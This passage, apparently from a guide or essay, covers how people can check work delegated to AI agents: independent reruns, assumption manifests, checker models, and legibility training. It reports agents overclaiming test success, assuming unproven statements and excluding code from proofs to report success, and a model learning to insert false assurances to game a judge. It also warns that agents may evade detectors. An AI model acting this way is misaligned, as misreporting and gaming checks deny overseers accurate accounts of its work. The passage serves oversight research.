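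### Smaller changes, reruns and lists of assumptions

Splitting a change lets the delegator spend time where an error would do the most harm. Suppose an agent changes 400 lines of the booking program, and only 40 of them calculate prices. At 200 lines an hour, reading everything takes two hours, but reading a separate 40-line change takes 12 minutes. In the experiment cited in *AtomicCommitBench*, reviewers of split changes reported fewer false problems, which gives some support for splitting. Splitting fails if the pieces depend on each other in ways that a reviewer of one piece can't see, or if a change labelled "wording only" also alters a price.

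An agent can make its work easier to check directly by supplying one command that fetches the final code, sets it up on a clean machine, runs the checks and prints the results. In Philipp's solver project, a separate agent reran every check from a clean state before accepting any work. Independent reviews and tests found several defects in work that had passed the producing agent's own checks, and Philipp concludes that "only checks they cannot influence are evidence". The project did not measure how much reviewing time the reruns saved.

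A rerun can also check nothing. One of the project's comparison scripts compared no files because it had the wrong file names. As with tests, a delegator should first make sure that the command fails when something is wrong.

A list of assumptions shows a reader what nobody has checked. Philipp's agents had to keep a "trust manifest" of everything their proofs still assumed, with a reason for each item. Software compared the shortcuts it found in the code with those in the manifest, and stopped the work if they differed. This makes the list much more reliable than one the agent writes from memory, but the software can find only the kinds of shortcuts it recognizes. Deliberate attacks did not defeat the verified checkers, but some of the ordinary software enforcing the project's rules initially let violations through.

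Ordinary assumptions are harder to scan for. No program can reliably detect, for example, that an agent assumed a family lived outside Washington State. Agents can also protect themselves by listing everything that could go wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding reports only for avoiding false claims would encourage this excessive caution. In the missing tooltip case, a good correction would keep the locations the agent had updated and flag only the chart button.

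### A model that checks the report first

A separate model can compare the report with the trace before the delegator opens either. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their test, but a checker that catches far fewer can still be useful. If its findings take one minute to read, and the other figures are as before, it saves more time than it takes when it finds more than 1/(0.2 × 120), or about 4%, of the errors. This estimate leaves out false alarms and the cost of running the model.

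The main danger is that the checker shares the agent's mistake. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewing agents often receive the same evidence as the writer, so they confirm that a report is consistent without noticing that it answers the wrong question. The AI Scientist's reviewer could not connect the accuracy figures with the original aim of reducing cost. A checker is more independent when it has the delegator's request and access to the finished product. If it finds no problems, people may still check less carefully themselves.

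### An overclaiming report, rewritten

In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode. It tested the plugin's initialization separately, using a mock client in place of OpenCode, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that it would no longer hang. The user tried it immediately, and it still hung.

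The test was real, but it had never used OpenCode's actual services. The word "should" expressed some doubt without telling the user what the agent had left untested. A report limited to what the trace established could read:

> I rebuilt the plugin, and it passed a separate initialization test in 19 ms, using a mock client. I have not started it inside OpenCode, so I don't know whether the hang is fixed. The next check is to start OpenCode with this build.

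Yang and colleagues suggest an even shorter version that gives the test result and adds that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked". Both versions report the agent's real progress and make the missing check obvious. Neither would have fixed the plugin, and this user tried it right away anyway. The clearer report would matter more to someone about to send the plugin to customers. If the agent could start OpenCode itself, it should do that before reporting instead of leaving the check to the user.

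### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
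2. The prover practices two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The ideal result, which real models only approximate, is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it.

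The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. After checkability training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model now solved more problems. But it solved about 60% of them, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

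The experiment required problems with known answers, and some of the human studies had design flaws. In one flawed study, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as training continued. In another, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier did not significantly change how accurately people judged its solutions.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The pair got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method. Kim and Lee suggest that the 22.3% may be low partly because that model could not reason before writing its solution.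 The models were small and old, and no people judged the results.

More recent work confirms that training for right answers doesn't reliably produce reasoning that others can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model reached the same answer when given only the reasoning as when also given the question. A small model did worse on this test in 17 of 40 tasks after training that rewarded only correct answers. Adding a reward for sufficient reasoning improved the test results without reducing accuracy. *VeriLogic* (2026) breaks logical reasoning into steps that software can check formally, and rewards the steps as well as the outcome.

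All these experiments used self-contained problems. None trained an agent to write a checkable report about hours of work on someone's files, where many important claims have no answer key.

### Agents that learn to look checkable

If developers or delegators reward checkable reports, agents may learn to write reports that only look checkable, with links, test output and a modest list of limitations. There are already signs of this. In Philipp's security project, an agent that couldn't prove some statements told the prover to assume them and reported success. After a rule prohibited this, agents instead excluded code from the proof in many places. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate tools' responses, which learned to insert assurances of success. This raised its scores from a model judge but not its accuracy. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect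 detector could similarly teach them to evade it.

The objection is more serious for some checks than for others. An agent can satisfy a sound proof checker only by supplying a valid proof, so trying harder to pass does no harm as long as the agent can't change the specification or the checker. But an agent can improve a reader's impression of the work without improving the work itself. The designs least vulnerable to the objection therefore take their evidence from something the agent doesn't control, such as an example the delegator chose.

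Even these checks can lose value without anyone noticing. If agents learn to avoid the errors that a 10-minute check exposes but keep making others, the check's chance of finding an error might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. It would then save only 9.6 minutes, less than the time it takes, although the reports would look as well supported as before.

A delegator can find out whether a quick check still works by occasionally checking accepted work much more thoroughly. Reading the traces of a random tenth of accepted tasks adds an average of three minutes per accepted task. It takes many audits to tell. Ten audited tasks would include an average of about 0.5 wrong results if the quick check still found 80% of errors and about 1.3 if it found only 40%, a difference too small to notice. A company that runs thousands of tasks could find out fairly soon, but a hotel manager with a few tasks a month would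 have to rely on somebody else's measurements.
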